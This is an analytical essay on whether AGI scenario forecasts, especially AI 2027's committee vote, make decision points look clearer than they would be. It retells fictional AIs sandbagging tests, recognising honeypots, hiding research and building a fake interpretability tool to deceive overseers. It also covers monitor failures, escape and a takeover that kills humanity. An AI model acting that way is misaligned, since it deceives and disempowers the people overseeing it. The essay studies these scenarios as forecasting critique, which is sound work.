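# Do AGI scenario forecasts make decision points look clearer than they would be?

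## Branch points in AGI scenario forecasts and the four objections to them

A scenario forecast is a dated story about how events could unfold, including which company trains which system in which month, what governments do about it, and what goes wrong. Other forecasts give a probability for an event or extend a trend line. Several recent scenario forecasts concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), which *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) defines as AI that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level.

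Some AGI scenario forecasts have a branch point, where the story splits into alternative continuations. In the best-known example, *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, the split comes when a committee of ten votes on whether to keep using an AI that may be working against its makers. Humanity dies out in one continuation and survives in the other.

A branch point is the place in a written scenario where the story splits. Its real-world counterpart is a decision juncture, a moment when identifiable people can make a choice with large and lasting consequences. A writer who wants two endings has to put the split somewhere, and readers follow it most easily if a few people choose between two options. But there are several reasons to doubt that the development of AGI would offer anyone such a moment.

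### Why forecasters write stories

In a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, explained why it tells a concrete story. He said that people who worried about AI takeover tended to discuss it in general terms without working out what it would look like. In his view, a concrete story gives sceptics something definite to dispute, helps those who agree with it decide what to work on first, and reaches people who would not finish an abstract argument. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) adds that concrete predictions let anyone check years later who was right.

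Every specific claim a writer adds makes the whole story less likely to come true. Lifland gives the example of the goals of the story's AIs. The authors forced themselves to pick one hypothesis about those goals, which Lifland recalls considering perhaps 10 or 20% likely.

Choosing the most likely event at every step causes a subtler distortion. In Lifland's illustration, each month has a 3% chance of something extraordinary. The best guess for any given month is that nothing extraordinary happens, so a writer who always follows the best guess produces an uneventful story. Yet over the 33 months from April 2025 to the end of 2027, the chance of at least one such event is 1 − 0.97³³, or about 63%. Lifland thinks the team probably included too few such events. Max Harms made the same criticism six days after publication, calling the scenario "unrealistically smooth" in *Thoughts on AI 2027*,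 an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety nonprofit. Because the scenario leaves out most wars, scandals and freak events, little competes for anyone's attention with the one branch point it includes.

Branches serve a different purpose by showing how decisions could change the outcome. Sarma and colleagues, whose review for the research organisation RAND was drafted mainly by language models under their direction, point out that an official can learn little from a bare "20% chance" about whether any particular action would change the figure. They want forecasters to ask conditional questions, such as what happens to the timeline if investment, strategy or diplomacy changes. A branching story is one way to write a conditional forecast. The think tank CFG used another, publishing five parallel scenarios that range from a plateau in AI capabilities to a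 rapid takeoff. It identified decision points for policymakers without predicting a single outcome.

### How the authors wrote AI 2027

Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, published a shorter scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*, in August 2021. It got many things wrong, but Kokotajlo foresaw sweeping export controls on AI chips and $100 million training runs more than a year before ChatGPT came out. OpenAI hired Kokotajlo in 2022. As Scott Alexander recounts in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Kokotajlo broke publicly with the company in 2024 and then founded the AI Futures Project to write the sequel. Kokotajlo wrote the content with Lifland, a top-ranked competitive forecaster; Thomas Larsen, who had founded the Center for AI Policy; and Romeo Dean, a Harvard student who specialised in chips. Alexander, a well-known blogger whom the AI Futures Project's *About Us* page credits with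 the fun parts, rewrote the drafts in a livelier style.

Work began in early 2024 with a draft written mostly by Lifland. The team wrote the first period, up to mid-2025, asked what would happen next, wrote the following period, and continued until they reached an ending. They then discarded the draft and started again, repeating this many times. Kokotajlo and colleagues say they did not aim for any particular ending. They drew on comments from more than 100 people and on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people play governments, companies or AIs and respond to a developing scenario.

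In the finished story, a fictional American company called OpenBrain uses AI to speed up its own AI research. China steals one of its models, and the race between the two countries gets closer. During 2027, OpenBrain's systems progress from automating coding to superintelligence (AI much better than the best humans at every cognitive task). As they improve, they become misaligned, meaning their goals differ from the ones their developers intended. Staff notice warning signs, someone leaks them to the *New York Times*, and the committee votes.

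The team first wrote the race ending, in which the committee keeps using the suspect AI. They then wrote the slowdown ending, in which the committee restricts it, to show a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same premises. Lifland told AXRP that they also wanted to know what success would look like and which decision points separated it from failure, and that they worried a single ending would make them seem more confident than they were. They tried to write a slowdown that would still end well if two or three months of extra safety work turned out not to be enough, but could not come up with one that seemed realistic.

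The two endings therefore have different origins. Inference Magazine's *Review: AI 2027* complains that the scenario reads like a "backwards rationalisation" for how runaway AI progress could happen. This contradicts the team's account of how they wrote the race ending, but it is close to Lifland's description of the slowdown ending, for which the team assumed success and asked what could have led to it.

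In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that measurable quantities were progressing at about 65% of the pace in the AI 2027 scenario. They raised that estimate to about 75% in July 2026. The team's forecast dates first moved later, then earlier again. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast on 10 November that AI able to replace a company's human researchers will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They give a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

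*AI 2027* presents its scenario as a prediction and explicitly not as a recommendation. *AI 2040: Plan A*, published by the same team in July 2026, recommends a verified slowdown agreed between the United States and China, as Axios' *First look* (2026) reported.

### Four objections

There are four separate objections to branch points: that the evidence would be ambiguous, that many people would decide, that the choice would consist of many small approvals, and that the decisive moment is visible only in hindsight. Few critics make all four, and a critic who makes one may reject another. The arguments are spread across reviews, comment threads and older work on organisations and human judgement. Any of the four could be true without the others. For example, the evidence could be ambiguous even if a single chief executive made the decision.

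Harms expects many alarms, all ambiguous enough that people in power learn to ignore them. Models would act wildly misaligned at some times and be extremely cooperative at others, and managers would treat them like difficult employees and try better management. Harms also thinks that concern about misalignment depends heavily on what a person already believed. If so, the same memo could alarm one committee member and leave another unmoved. Researchers could test the claim about ambiguity by checking whether informed people who saw the same evidence from real incidents agreed on what it meant. The claim would fail if developers could expect evidence, convincing even to reasonable sceptics, that an AI was hiding its misalignment and working towards its own goals.

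Harms also supplies much of the argument that decisions would be spread across many people. AI 2027 gives OpenBrain a lead of at least three months over its rivals. Harms considers this very wrong, because ideas spread through spies and through researchers who change employers, talk at parties and publish results, which keeps the leading companies close together. The critic SE Gyges, whose exchange with a defender of the scenario appears in *SE Gyges response to AI 2027*, likewise objects that the story leaves out every American competitor. In the LessWrong discussion of *Thoughts on AI 2027*, one of the scenario's authors conceded that the race had turned out closer than expected, but still thought a lead of a couple of months in a few years' time was a reasonable guess. If several companies have comparable systems, a vote at one of them would have little effect on the overall outcome. One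 way to test this objection would be to count the people and organisations that could each have stopped a given step by refusing. Harms, who contributes most to the objection, still finds the scenario's central device, an oversight committee, plausible.

The claim about small approvals applies a general finding. Carol Weiss, who studied how officials use research, coined the term "decision accretion" for a policy that builds up from many small steps without anyone deciding on it as a whole. Weiss was writing about government, so whether AI companies work the same way needs separate evidence. That evidence would need to show whether any meeting had "continue or stop" on its agenda or whether each one covered only the next step.

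AI 2027 itself includes a long period after the vote in which control passes gradually to the AIs without any further vote. In Lifland's account of the race ending, OpenBrain's staff start handing strategic decisions to their AIs because the AIs are better at them, and within months the AIs are making nearly all of them. Officials follow when they see how much more productive other users have become. By 2030, humans may still formally approve decisions, but they have little power to refuse.

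The hindsight claim also rests on hindsight bias, psychologists' term for the tendency of people who know an outcome to overrate how foreseeable it was. Anyone who has read both endings of a scenario knows two outcomes that the characters do not. Kokotajlo had already accepted something close to this objection in *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over*, which argues that the date that matters is the point of no return, when people working to reduce AI risk lose the ability to reduce it much, and that it might come years before any of the usual milestones. In *Quickly, There’s No Time* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz doubts that there will be a particular moment at all. He expects humans to gradually lose the ability to change course, though he still finds "point of no return" a useful phrase. Records from the time could test the hindsight claim by showing whether the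 people involved described a moment as decisive then or only once they knew how things had turned out.

Some writers think that stories of gradual change overlook more than branching forecasts do. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes accounts in which humans lose influence little by little. It argues that public sentiment and expert debate about AI feed back into decisions, and that such social mechanisms are likely to produce branching futures. This is a fair warning against treating gradual drift as the default. But the paper leaves the conditions under which any one mechanism becomes decisive to later research, so it does little to help readers judge whether a particular fork is realistic.

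### Three senses of "clear"

Evidence is clear when informed people who see it agree on what it means. An occasion for deciding is clear when particular people must choose between stated options by a known time. Stakes are clear when those people know how much depends on the choice. A criminal jury has a clear occasion and clear stakes even when the evidence is unclear. A town that grants building permits on a flood plain one house at a time may have excellent maps and know how much damage a flood would do, but never have a clear occasion for deciding whether people should live there.

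The objection about ambiguity concerns the evidence. The objections about many deciders and small approvals concern the moment of decision, and hindsight affects both that moment and the stakes. AI 2027 is clearest about the moment of decision, which is a single vote by one committee. Its evidence is less definite, since in Lifland's summary it "seems like" the AIs are trying to sabotage safety research.

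Retelling a scenario can make its branch point look even clearer. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) summarizes the scenario as ending 2027 "with a choice that determines humanity's future" and has OpenBrain's leadership vote on it, whereas in Lifland's account people from the company and the government vote together. In *LessDoom*, the blogger Sergey predicted that most readers would ignore the disclaimers and take the two branches as a serious policy endorsement.

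Readers take away different ideas of the stakes, though. US Vice President JD Vance told the interviewer Ross Douthat that he had read the paper. Asked whether the government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control, Vance said he did not know, because China might not pause too. Gyges takes this as a sign that the arms-race plot drowned out the safety message. Another commenter in the same thread was encouraged that Vance did not dismiss a pause outright.

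The stakes also look clearer in the scenario than they did to its authors, because each of its two endings can show only one outcome. The slowdown ending goes well partly because the committee votes to slow down and partly because a few months of extra safety work happen to be enough. Lifland agreed with AXRP's host that humanity gets luckier in that ending than it should, and Harms saw "wildly optimistic miracles" in it. Extinction in the race ending was not a confident forecast either. Lifland puts the chance that a misaligned AI would kill everyone below 50%, and recalls that many of the authors were close to 50% when they wrote the scenario. The authors thought the vote would change the odds, but they disagreed about how much.

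## The October 2027 committee vote in AI 2027

By September 2027 in the story, OpenBrain's research depends on Agent-4, an AI that is better at AI research than any human. The company runs 300,000 copies at about 50 times human thinking speed, which together make roughly a year of algorithmic progress every week. An older model, Agent-3, is supposed to check Agent-4 but understands it less and less, partly because Agent-4 thinks in "neuralese", an internal code made of numbers instead of English words. OpenBrain's human staff can barely follow what is going on.

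AI 2027 tells the reader at this point that Agent-4 is misaligned. Most of its training rewarded success at difficult tasks, and only a small part aimed at honesty. Outside a narrow range of checkable claims, the training could not distinguish honest answers from ones that only looked honest. Agent-4 ended up caring about succeeding at tasks and advancing AI research. It treats the Spec, OpenBrain's written rules for its models, much as a profit-minded chief executive treats regulations. OpenBrain wants Agent-4's successor, Agent-5, to follow the Spec, but Agent-4 intends to make Agent-5 serve Agent-4 instead.

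Nobody at OpenBrain knows this. All they have is a handful of odd test results.

### The evidence in the memo

Agent-3 finds that Agent-4 gets better at some alignment tasks (research on making AIs pursue the goals their developers intend) when random noise disturbs its workings. Noise normally makes an AI worse, so the improvement suggests that Agent-4 was deliberately doing those tasks badly and that the noise interfered. Most other tasks show no such improvement. Agent-4 had expected such a test and deliberately did badly on some unrelated tasks too, to spoil the comparison, but it guessed wrong about which tasks the testers would use.

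The other warning comes from probes, which detect particular topics in an AI's internal activity. They show copies of Agent-4 thinking about deception and AI takeover. That would be unremarkable during safety research, but the probes also go off when Agent-4 is working on something else.

In Appendix K, a note on how the AIs' goals change during training, Kokotajlo and colleagues explain why these results are inconclusive. Probes give false positives, and OpenBrain can't rule out that every warning sign so far is one. Agent-3 also sets honeypots, staged situations that give a misaligned AI a chance to misbehave. Agent-4 behaves well in them, but they are shorter and simpler than its real work, so it can tell that they are tests.

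The clearest result comes from experiments on model organisms, AIs that researchers deliberately make misaligned to study them. The experiments show that an AI working against OpenBrain would keep doing so through further training, and that the company's tests would not reliably reveal it. The lack of proof against Agent-4 is therefore only weak evidence that it is safe. But the experiments don't show that Agent-4 is dangerous either, and AI 2027 says there is "no smoking gun".

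Each oddity on its own could be explained by the usual unpredictability of AI systems. OpenBrain's alignment researchers think the oddities together show that Agent-4 is working against the company, and they circulate a memo making the case. In a footnote, AI 2027 calls it very plausible that nobody would catch scheming of this sort, so OpenBrain could easily have had less evidence than this.

### How the question reaches a committee

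The safety team asks OpenBrain to shelve Agent-4, bring back Agent-3, and have it design a more transparent successor, even a less capable one. The company's leaders are interested, but the evidence is circumstantial, and DeepCent, the leading Chinese company, is only two months behind. In Lifland's retelling for AXRP, OpenBrain first decides to keep going because it believes the safety problems are under control, and only then does an employee quit and leak the memo. That first decision is easy to miss in the original, but it means the company has already chosen to continue, without a vote, before the committee votes.

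The *New York Times* publishes the story in October. The public learns that Agent-4 exists and that, in tests, it was extremely skilled at persuasion and at designing biological weapons, and could do most white-collar jobs. Congress issues subpoenas. European leaders accuse the United States of creating a rogue AGI and hold summits to demand a pause, joined by India, Israel, Russia and China. One in five Americans names AI as the country's most important problem.

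The White House worries about misalignment, job losses, and how much power one private company is gaining. It considers replacing OpenBrain's chief executive but backs off when employees protest. Instead it expands an existing government contract to set up the Oversight Committee, which includes company leaders and several government employees.

The concerned researchers ask the committee to stop all internal use of Agent-4. They argue that years of progress are happening in weeks, that the whole project depends on an AI that may be misaligned, and that continuing to trust it carries a serious risk of AI takeover. Other researchers and executives reply that the evidence is inconclusive and that a slowdown would give away America's lead unless the government sabotaged the Chinese project, probably with military strikes, or negotiated a last-minute treaty. Appendix K gives their side another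 argument, which is that even a misaligned Agent-4 can't do much harm while Agent-3 watches it inside a secure data centre.

The chief executive pretends to be neutral and offers a compromise. Agent-4 would get extra safety training and better monitoring, and work would continue at almost full speed.

### Two votes of 6–4

The committee votes 6–4 to continue internal use of Agent-4 in the race ending and 6–4 to slow down and reassess in the slowdown ending. AI 2027 does not identify the two of its ten members who switch sides. It attributes the slowdown vote to immense public pressure and the members' fear of misalignment. But the story splits only after the leak and the briefings, so the members in the race ending face the same angry public and have heard the same arguments.

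Neither vote gives the concerned researchers what they asked for. The race vote leads to something like the chief executive's compromise. The morning after either vote, Agent-4 is still working inside OpenBrain under some additional safety measure. The endings diverge because these measures affect the evidence differently.

In the race ending, OpenBrain edits the Spec and retrains Agent-4 a little with a new technique, and the warning signs disappear. The narrator then tells the reader that the problem was real and the fixes did not work. Agent-4 has only become more careful, so the company has removed the symptoms that might have led it to the cause. Weaker AIs still flag some of Agent-4's explanations as suspicious, and the alignment team writes more urgent memos, which the company ignores along with many earlier ones.

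The committee's evidence gets worse after OpenBrain deploys Agent-5 internally in November. Agent-5 knows what evidence would make the committee stop it and ensures that none appears. It builds a fake tool for reading AI minds, which gives correct results in every test case but reports Agent-5's own thoughts as harmless. This reassures the committee, which grants Agent-5 more autonomy based on evidence that looks fairly clear but is wrong.

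The race ending contains another chance to stop. In November, Chinese safety researchers persuade their country's leader that misalignment is a real danger, and he offers large concessions in return for a treaty to pause. OpenBrain's leaders ask the US President why America should stop while it is winning. The President nods, and the race continues. That refusal may matter as much as the committee's vote, but AI 2027 gives it only a few lines and no alternative ending.

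### The slowdown happens in stages

After the slowdown vote, the committee's accelerationist faction is still strong, and OpenBrain leaves Agent-4 running but locks the memory bank that its copies share. The half a million copies, which could previously exchange thoughts directly, must now message each other in English on Slack. Any of them may still be misaligned, but they can no longer coordinate easily.

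This causes trouble for Agent-4, which has already told many lies, because copies that can't consult each other have to make up new lies to protect the old ones. The alignment team uses weaker AIs to read all the Slack messages and pick out the lies, then trains a new lie detector on them. OpenBrain's earlier lie detectors raised so many false alarms that the company ignored them.

OpenBrain also brings in several dozen outside alignment researchers, which multiplies its expertise by five and reduces groupthink. They isolate saved versions of Agent-4 from one week ago, two weeks ago and so on, and ask each the same questions about its past research. All of them claim that the work is too complicated for humans to understand. The experts doubt this, and when they press for details, the versions contradict one another.

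The team learns that Agent-4 has largely worked out how to understand the internal workings of AIs like itself, and has hidden its findings so that it could use them to control Agent-5. OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down only after this discovery. According to a footnote, this evidence was enough for the company's leaders and would have been far more than enough for most people.

Even the shutdown doesn't end OpenBrain's rapid AI research or its use of Agent-4. According to another footnote, OpenBrain enlists Agent-4's help to train the next model, Safer-1, because research is moving too fast for unaided humans to keep up. Safer-1 is also misaligned, but it reasons in readable English, so humans can see what it is thinking. It speeds up AI research by a factor of 20, compared with 70 for Agent-4.

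The slowdown ending is a series of decisions. The committee's 6–4 vote authorises a pause for reassessment, the memory lock and the interrogations produce new evidence, and OpenBrain's leaders decide on a shutdown after seeing it. If the copies of Agent-4 had given consistent accounts, the committee could have concluded after the same vote that Agent-4 was fine.

### What the story makes clearer than it would be

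AI 2027 gives the committee uncertain evidence and a hard choice, but it simplifies almost everything around that choice. In the scenario, one company matters most in America, although Harms and others doubt that any company would have such a lead. One committee can decide for that company. It votes once, in October 2027, and each result leads to one outcome.

The fast pace also makes the vote look like a clearer decision point. The leak, the creation of the committee, the vote, the interrogations, the shutdown and the training of Safer-1 all take place in October. Real governments would struggle to appoint a committee in that time. The scenario moves this fast because Agent-4 makes a year's progress in a week, so a slower committee would act too late. But the speed also makes a chain of separate events look like a single crisis. The vote takes place only because Agent-3 catches Agent-4,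 the researchers write a memo, someone leaks it, and the White House responds with a committee instead of a new chief executive or a statement of concern.

The date seems to matter less to the authors than to readers. On the Dwarkesh Podcast in April 2025, Kokotajlo placed the turning point in mid-2027 and spoke of an alignment crisis in August. In the published scenario, OpenBrain finds the warning signs in September and the committee votes in October.

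The narrator does the most to make the decision look clear. Readers learn that Agent-4 is scheming before they learn that anyone suspects it, and the narrator later names the month in which humans probably lost their last chance of keeping control. This makes the six members who vote to continue look reckless, but the members have seen only a noise experiment and some probes with a record of false alarms.

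### Harms's objection

In the essay for MIRI, Harms predicts that leaders will learn to ignore ambiguous alarms. On this view, the evidence in any one case might be weak, and every alarm that passes without disaster would make the next one easier to dismiss.

Harms expects that by August 2027 several AIs at about the level of Agent-3 will have tried to escape their data centres, fallen for honeypots and lied to their operators, and that only alignment researchers will care. When the *Times* publishes its story, Harms imagines respectable people calling it exaggerated, the company's press office offering a calmer account, and some other political drama taking over the news. Harms also points out that four in five Americans in the scenario do not name AI as the top problem.

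Harms also doubts that Donald Trump or Xi Jinping would take misalignment as seriously as the slowdown ending requires, because how people respond to evidence depends so much on what they already believe. Harms thinks leaders who have spent their careers managing people would expect better oversight to solve the problem, rather than conclude they need a fundamentally different kind of AI. Harms is not confident in this view, because people who think more like engineers, such as Elon Musk or Sam Altman, might influence these leaders.

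Harms's objection is to the slowdown ending of AI 2027, in which the committee acts on an ambiguous alarm. Harms calls the scenario's line about the pile of ignored memos "spot-on" and treats the race ending as the only realistic one.

### How one file of evidence can split a committee

A small calculation shows how much prior beliefs can matter. The numbers are illustrative and do not come from *AI 2027*. Suppose that red flags like those in the memo would appear 90% of the time if Agent-4 were scheming, and 40% of the time if it were not, because the detectors are unreliable and Agent-4 often thinks about deception for legitimate reasons. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of scheming for someone who started with a prior *p*:

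P(scheming | red flags) = 0.9*p* / (0.9*p* + 0.4(1 − *p*))

A committee member who began at 20% ends up at 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.32), or 36%. One who began at 5% reaches only 11%, and one who began at 60% reaches 77%. All three read the same file, accepted the same error rates and reasoned correctly. Their final estimates are further apart in percentage points than those of all but the most extreme members of many real committees.

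Their votes also depend on what they think is at stake. Suppose a member votes to slow down whenever the probability of scheming, multiplied by the harm of an AI takeover, exceeds the harm of losing the lead to China. If losing the lead would be a quarter as bad as a takeover, the threshold is 25%, and two of the three members vote to slow down. If it would be half as bad, the threshold is 50%, and only one does. A modest change in how bad members think losing the lead would be can therefore reverse the majority, even if the evidence about Agent-4 stays the same. The threshold rises further if members accept the argument that Agent-3 can keep Agent-4 under control.

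The members could also disagree about how to combine the red flags. The memo's case rests on several oddities that point the same way. Three independent flags, each as strong as the one in the example, would move the member who began at 20% to 74%. But if the flags share an innocent cause, such as Agent-4's constant exposure to safety research, three may be little stronger as evidence than one, and the member would end up near 36%. Nobody at OpenBrain can easily check whether the flags are independent.

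A member who has seen many red flags come to nothing may decide that they appear 70% of the time when a model isn't scheming, rather than 40%. The same evidence then raises a 20% prior that the model is scheming to only 24%. This is a reasonable response if the earlier alarms were false, but a bad mistake if they were real and somebody had merely trained the symptoms away, as happens in the race ending.

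Stronger evidence would bring the members closer to agreement. A member who starts at a 5% probability of scheming needs evidence more than 19 times as likely under scheming as without it to pass 50%. If the red flags still appeared in 90% of scheming cases, their false-alarm rate would have to fall from 40% to below 5%. The contradictory answers in the slowdown ending might be that strong. They would be if separated copies contradicted each other about their research 90% of the time when scheming and 3% of the time when honest, and if this result were independent of the earlier flags.

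| Belief in scheming before the memo | After the red flags | After the contradictory answers too |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 11% | 78% |
| 20% | 36% | 94% |
| 60% | 77% | 99% |

Before the interrogations, the three members put the probability that Agent-4 is scheming at between 11% and 77%. Afterwards, all three think it probably is, and they vote unanimously for the same option whether the threshold is 25% or 50%. The example depends on the 3% figure, which could be far too low. Honest AIs also contradict themselves, and the more often they do, the weaker the evidence from the interrogations.

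### The authors' replies

Kokotajlo accepts that the evidence is weak and treats this as the reason for the branch. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, he described the evidence as "very speculative and inconclusive", mostly lie detectors going off, perhaps falsely. In the race ending, the company continues because it is competing with China and has no conclusive evidence. On this account, one should expect a narrow vote. If the evidence had been conclusive, a 6–4 majority for continuing would be much harder to believe, and the story would have no natural place to split.

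Alexander went further on the same podcast and made much of the same argument as Harms. He said that ten years earlier, people would have named an AI that lies as the sign that misalignment was serious. Now, he said, AIs lie all the time, and everyone, including him, dismisses it because they understand how training causes it. He expects the same with each new failure. People will find it strange, developers will train it away, and at some point an AI will make the last mistake that anyone worries about.

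His interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel, replied that surprises have also gone the other way. Some people who worried about AI once thought it would be nearly impossible to tell an AI what you wanted without it disastrously misunderstanding you, but ordinary progress in language models largely solved that problem. A member with a low prior could reasonably cite this history to the committee.

AI 2027's authors also disagree widely, despite having much the same information. When asked for their probability that advanced AI ends in catastrophe, Kokotajlo said about 70% and Alexander about 20%, although they had just finished writing the same scenario. That question is broader than whether one particular AI is scheming, but the gap is nearly as wide as the one between the members in the example. When AXRP asked how the team decided that its AIs would be misaligned, Lifland said it was probably the team's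 median view going in, and that views are hard to change. He said they had tried to stay open to changing their minds, and that he was confused about how likely alignment was to go well.

Lifland has also sketched a forecast that would handle ambiguity better. It would simulate AI development step by step, separately recording the AI's goals, the test results, and what people believe. Many runs would show how often a company with a misaligned AI gets a clear warning, and how often a company with a safe one gets a false alarm. Lifland doubts it would be useful yet, because nobody has a good way to estimate whether a given training process produces misaligned goals. *AI 2027* in effect shows two runs in which the AI is misaligned and the tests only partly work. It has no run in which the committee slows down and finds out that Agent-4 was harmless, although most members may think Agent-4 is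 likely harmless when they vote.

In *Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland on Their AI 2027 Report* (Frazier, Kokotajlo and colleagues, 2025), a Lawfare podcast episode, Kokotajlo gave a practical reason for having only two endings. The team would have shown a range of possibilities with unlimited time, but its resources were limited, so it chose two continuations from one branch point. In Appendix L, the authors write that they explored many other branches, are not particularly attached to this one, and would like critics to write their own. They do not describe the branches they dropped, so readers can't tell whether this committee was typical of them.

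In Appendix M, the authors respond to readers who take the slowdown ending as advice. They do not endorse many of the choices people make in either ending, but they say that choosing the slowdown is better than choosing the race. They therefore have a view about how the committee should vote.

Alexander has suggested that a different decision may matter more. In Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, he argues that letting AIs think in neuralese dooms alignment, because researchers can no longer read an AI's reasoning or its messages to other AIs. He hopes that real researchers facing this choice will remember it as the one that doomed humanity in the story. In both endings, Agent-4 already thinks in neuralese when the committee meets, and the slowdown succeeds largely because OpenBrain goes back to English. If Alexander is right, the committee's evidence is ambiguous because of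 a technical choice OpenBrain made months earlier to improve performance.

### How far the objection succeeds

The objection does little to weaken the story's account of the evidence. Before Harms wrote, *AI 2027* had already described unreliable detectors, a divided staff and a company that ignores its own safety team. Critics who say that it gives its decision-makers an obvious warning are thinking of what the narrator tells the reader rather than what the characters know.

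Harms's prediction is a bigger problem for the slowdown ending. There, six members vote to slow down on evidence that AI 2027 itself calls inconclusive. The only reasons it offers are public pressure and fear, which are equally present when six members vote the other way. Nothing in the story rules out a majority for slowing down, and people often act on weak evidence when the public is angry or the stakes are high. But AI 2027 gives no particular reason to expect that majority, and its own account of China points the other way. In the slowdown ending, DeepCent knows what happened with Agent-4 and suspects that its own AI has the same problem. It can't slow down without falling further behind, so the Chinese leadership gives in to wishful thinking and picks a quick fix that seems likely to work, as Harms predicts the American side would.

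The evidence in the slowdown ending also becomes conclusive remarkably fast. Within weeks, follow-up questions expose an AI that outthinks every human researcher. Harms expects an AI in Agent-4's position to have prepared for this. It would have read *AI 2027*, known that a committee might shut it down, and either escaped from its data centre or set up some response to a shutdown attempt. *AI 2027* treats escape as possible but too risky to be the AI's likeliest plan. Even if that is right, the interrogations could still fail for a simpler reason, for example if the AI gave vague but consistent answers.

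Even if the objection is right, a committee can still act before it knows the truth. Members can vote to slow down without agreeing that Agent-4 is scheming, as long as they agree on a measure, such as locking the shared memory, that would make a scheming AI behave differently from an honest one. Such a measure slows research while DeepCent is two months behind, so members who are confident that Agent-4 is safe will see little reason to support it. The member who thinks the probability of scheming is 11% and the member who thinks it is 77% may still find it easier to agree on a month of testing than on a shutdown.

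## Hindsight in AI 2027: naming the last month of human control

In the race ending, 2027 closes happily, with a rapidly growing economy, friendlier politics, and excellent new apps for everyone. Kokotajlo and colleagues then write that "in retrospect, this was probably the last month" when people could realistically have decided their own future.

That judgement comes from a narrator who knows how the story ends. Nobody in the story could have written that sentence. The people living through December 2027 don't know what is coming, and in mid-2030 the AI kills most people within hours and hunts down the rest, so no human is left to look back.

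### What the narrator knows

The sentence about December 2027 is what the philosopher Arthur Danto called a "narrative sentence", one that describes an event by referring to later ones. Danto imagined an Ideal Chronicler who learns of everything as it happens and records it perfectly (see *What did Danto show?*). In 1618 the Chronicler could record the event in Prague that set off the Thirty Years War, but could not write "the Thirty Years War begins", because nobody yet knew how long the war would last. Similarly, a character in December 2027 could guess that this might be the last good chance, but only someone who knows what happened in the following months can report that it was.

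The narrator's earlier verdict, that the problem with Agent-4 was real and the fixes didn't work, gives readers a different advantage. It concerns something that was already true in October 2027. OpenBrain could have found it out with better tests, as it does in the slowdown ending. Readers of the race ending therefore know both the AI's hidden goals and the future. Without that knowledge, the same events look much less alarming:

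| Time | What people in the story can observe | What only the narrator reveals |
|---|---|---|
| October 2027 | The warning signs stop after OpenBrain retrains Agent-4 | Agent-4 is still scheming, but more carefully |
| December 2027 | Rapid growth, calmer politics, and the best adviser anyone has ever had | Agent-5 is gathering power, and human control is probably in its last month |
| 2028 | The disasters that safety researchers predicted have not happened | Agent-5 has completely subverted the system that monitors it |
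| 2029 | The United States and China end their arms race and adopt a jointly designed AI | The deal is a bargain between two misaligned AIs |

A few people in the story warn that Agent-5 is gathering power, but their evidence is circumstantial. For example, it seems to play down arguments for actions that would go against its interests. Others remember earlier fears about AI-enabled bioweapons and stock market crashes that came to nothing, and discount the new warnings too. By 2028 some members of the AI safety community mistakenly concede that they were wrong. This is understandable, because a quiet year is what one would expect from a safe AI, and it will reassure people who don't think a dangerous AI would wait so patiently.

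### The vote comes before the point of no return

In AI 2027, the committee votes in October, but the narrator names December as the last month of plausible human control, so humans could still have recovered after the vote. In December Agent-5 could plausibly launch an open coup, but it decides against one because humans could probably still "pull the plug" if they tried. According to a footnote, humans also still have nuclear weapons and a lead in physical capabilities.

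Humans keep those means after the month ends, and in mid-2028 Agent-5 still formally needs permission for high-level decisions. Over the winter, though, powerful people come to depend on it more. Cabinet officials, military leaders and the most powerful members of Congress can now talk to Agent-5 directly, and almost everyone with access does so for hours every day. Within a few months, losing it would feel to them like losing a laptop and a best friend at once. Those who refuse to use it fall behind rivals who do. The dependence spreads from one user to the next without any meeting to discuss it. Unlike the branch point, which has a committee, a date and two options, the point of no return has only a date supplied by the narrator.

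The narrator states Agent-4's misalignment as a fact but writes "probably" about the last month of human control. That date depends on what would have happened if people had tried to shut Agent-5 down in, say, February 2028. In the story nobody tries, so even a complete record of events would not settle the question. A historian might choose a later month if they thought a serious scandal could still have turned officials against Agent-5, or November, when the President turned down China's offer of a pause, if they thought no American government would stop while it was winning.

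Kokotajlo had already separated these two dates in a 2020 post, *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over*, which gives three examples of how it could be too late to prevent a takeover while humans are still in charge. In the first, a superhuman AI is still confined, but nobody knows how to align it, and other developers will soon build and release their own. In the second, weaker AIs have spread through the economy and make so much money that political opposition blocks any slowdown. In the third, AI persuasion tools have made public debate so tribal that governments and AI projects can no longer take the risk seriously. None of these examples includes a vote, and the second resembles the winter of 2027–28 in the race ending. Kokotajlo also allows that people might lose influence gradually over several years, and that the loss might already have begun.

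The lead author had thus conceded that the decisive date could pass without any visible sign. But the post treats that date as something to forecast, mainly for career planning, since a plan that takes ten years to produce results is no help if the point of no return comes in five. People can make such forecasts without knowing how things turn out. The post does not discuss how knowing an ending changes a person's view of the events before it, which psychologists have studied directly.

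### Fischhoff's experiments

Critics of AI scenarios do not seem to have made this objection in terms of hindsight bias. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus comes closest in *The “AI 2027” Scenario*, which compares the scenario to the Linda problem, an experiment by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky in which a vivid detail made a description seem more probable when it should have made it seem less probable. Marcus's objection concerns how likely the whole story seems, rather than how foreseeable its ending looks afterwards. Applying hindsight bias to *AI 2027* therefore extends a general finding to a new case.

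The finding comes from Baruch Fischhoff's *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, published in 1975 and reprinted in 2003. Fischhoff gave students in Israel a description of about 150 words of an event they were unlikely to know about. One description covered the British campaign of 1814 against the Gurkhas of Nepal and listed four possible outcomes: a British victory, a Gurkha victory, and a stalemate with or without a peace settlement. One group read only this. Four other groups read the same text plus a sentence saying which outcome had occurred. Each group was told a different outcome, so three of the four received a false report. Everyone then estimated how likely each outcome had been, given the description.

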